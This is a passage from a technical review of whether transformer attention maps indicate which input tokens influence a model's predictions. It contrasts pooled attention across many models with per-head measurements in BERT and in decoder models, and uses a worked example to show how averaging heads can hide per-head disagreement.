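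They present this as a heuristic and note that heads that work together aren't randomly oriented. Induction heads, for instance, depend on an earlier head writing exactly what a later one reads. The argument also addresses the strength of a single long path, but the number of such paths grows very fast with depth. The measured correlation is therefore better evidence than the derivation.

Much of that correlation must reflect which tokens matter for predicting the text, whatever mechanism a model uses. Maiorca and colleagues found that marginal attention is nearly the same in very different models. Across 67 models, each model's scores for a document had an average correlation of 0.87 with the mean of the others. They then measured influence in four Mamba models, which have no attention heads. It correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average unweighted attention of the 67 models, compared with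 0.50 for influence measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Comparing two different documents can't detect this effect of the text, because the text changes along with everything else. A better control would pair a model's influence scores with another model's attention on the same document.

To explain this shared structure, Maiorca and colleagues prove that two models with nearly the same next-token scores must have similar influence profiles, if their Jacobians change slowly and satisfy two conditions on how predictions depend on earlier tokens. They acknowledge that the theory covers only influence and that the link to attention is empirical. The texts were mostly English and no longer than 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B was the only transformer for which they estimated the full Jacobian norms. For 16 models, they used a less computationally demanding approximation based on the gradient of the observed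 next word, and most of those models belong to two families.

### Why pooling can hide the gap

The correlation of 0.635 doesn't contradict the medians below 0.25 that Pascual and colleagues found in BERT's last layers. They compared one head's attention at one position with the dependence of that head's output. Pooling can turn poor agreement in every head into good agreement overall. Take an encoder in which the layers below two heads have mixed tokens A and C completely and left B alone:

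| | A | B | C | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | |
| Head 1, input contribution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Head 2, input contribution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Average, attention | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Average, input contribution | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Each head's attention assigns 30% of the total share incorrectly, but the errors are in opposite directions and cancel out when the heads are averaged. Summing over all output positions has a similar effect.

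Marginal attention also includes the early layers, where attention agreed better with input contributions even in BERT. The target also differs, since it is the model's predictions, and a late head with a misleading attention map may have little effect on the logits. Researchers can therefore reasonably use pooled attention to estimate, with little compute, which tokens influence a decoder's predictions, but the map of any single late head is unreliable for that purpose.

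### Evidence for single heads

Maiorca and colleagues also report per-head results, but these measure how much a head writes in total, not which tokens it depends on. Each head's share of the total is very stable, and the profile of heads from one document correlated at 0.95 with the model's average over the other documents. They used a related measure to decide how many stored tokens each head should keep when memory is short. On Qwen3-8B with three quarters of the storage removed, allocations based on attention while the model repeated a text scored 94.8 on a long-input benchmark, compared with 61.1 for allocations based on attention during ordinary reading. How much a head attends while reading is evidently a poor guide to how much it will be needed later.

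*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of single heads. They studied four language models on translations that depend on context, such as choosing a German pronoun whose gender follows from an earlier noun. For each head, they took the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weight between the ambiguous word and the word that resolves it. They then set that weight to 0.99 and checked whether translation improved.

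The gradients found many of the helpful heads when the loss compared the correct word with the wrong alternatives. They scored between 0.45 and 0.68 in seven tests, on a scale where 1 means that all the helpful heads rank first. With the ordinary log-probability of the correct word instead, the score was below 0.04 in six of the seven tests, so the choice of what to differentiate can matter more than the decision to use gradients. Maka and colleagues also found that a head's average attention to the relevant word doesn't necessarily relate to the model's performance, and they suggest that models contain redundant heads.

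Their gradients show what would happen if a head attended differently, whereas Pascual and colleagues measured what a head's output depends on under its actual attention. Neither Maka and colleagues nor Maiorca and colleagues compared each head's attention with its input contribution, so their results can't show whether the decline with depth in BERT also occurs in current decoders.

Anyone repeating the BERT measurement on such a model would first have to leave out the sink token and rescale the remaining scores. Otherwise, in a text of 50 tokens where the first token has 80% of a head's attention and 85% of its input contribution, the Pearson correlation would be above 0.99 even if the other 49 scores were unrelated. The comparison would also have to remove the effect of position, which the causal mask makes stronger than in BERT. For the previous-layer contribution, the result would also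 depend on whether the derivative is taken with respect to the hidden vectors before or after normalization.
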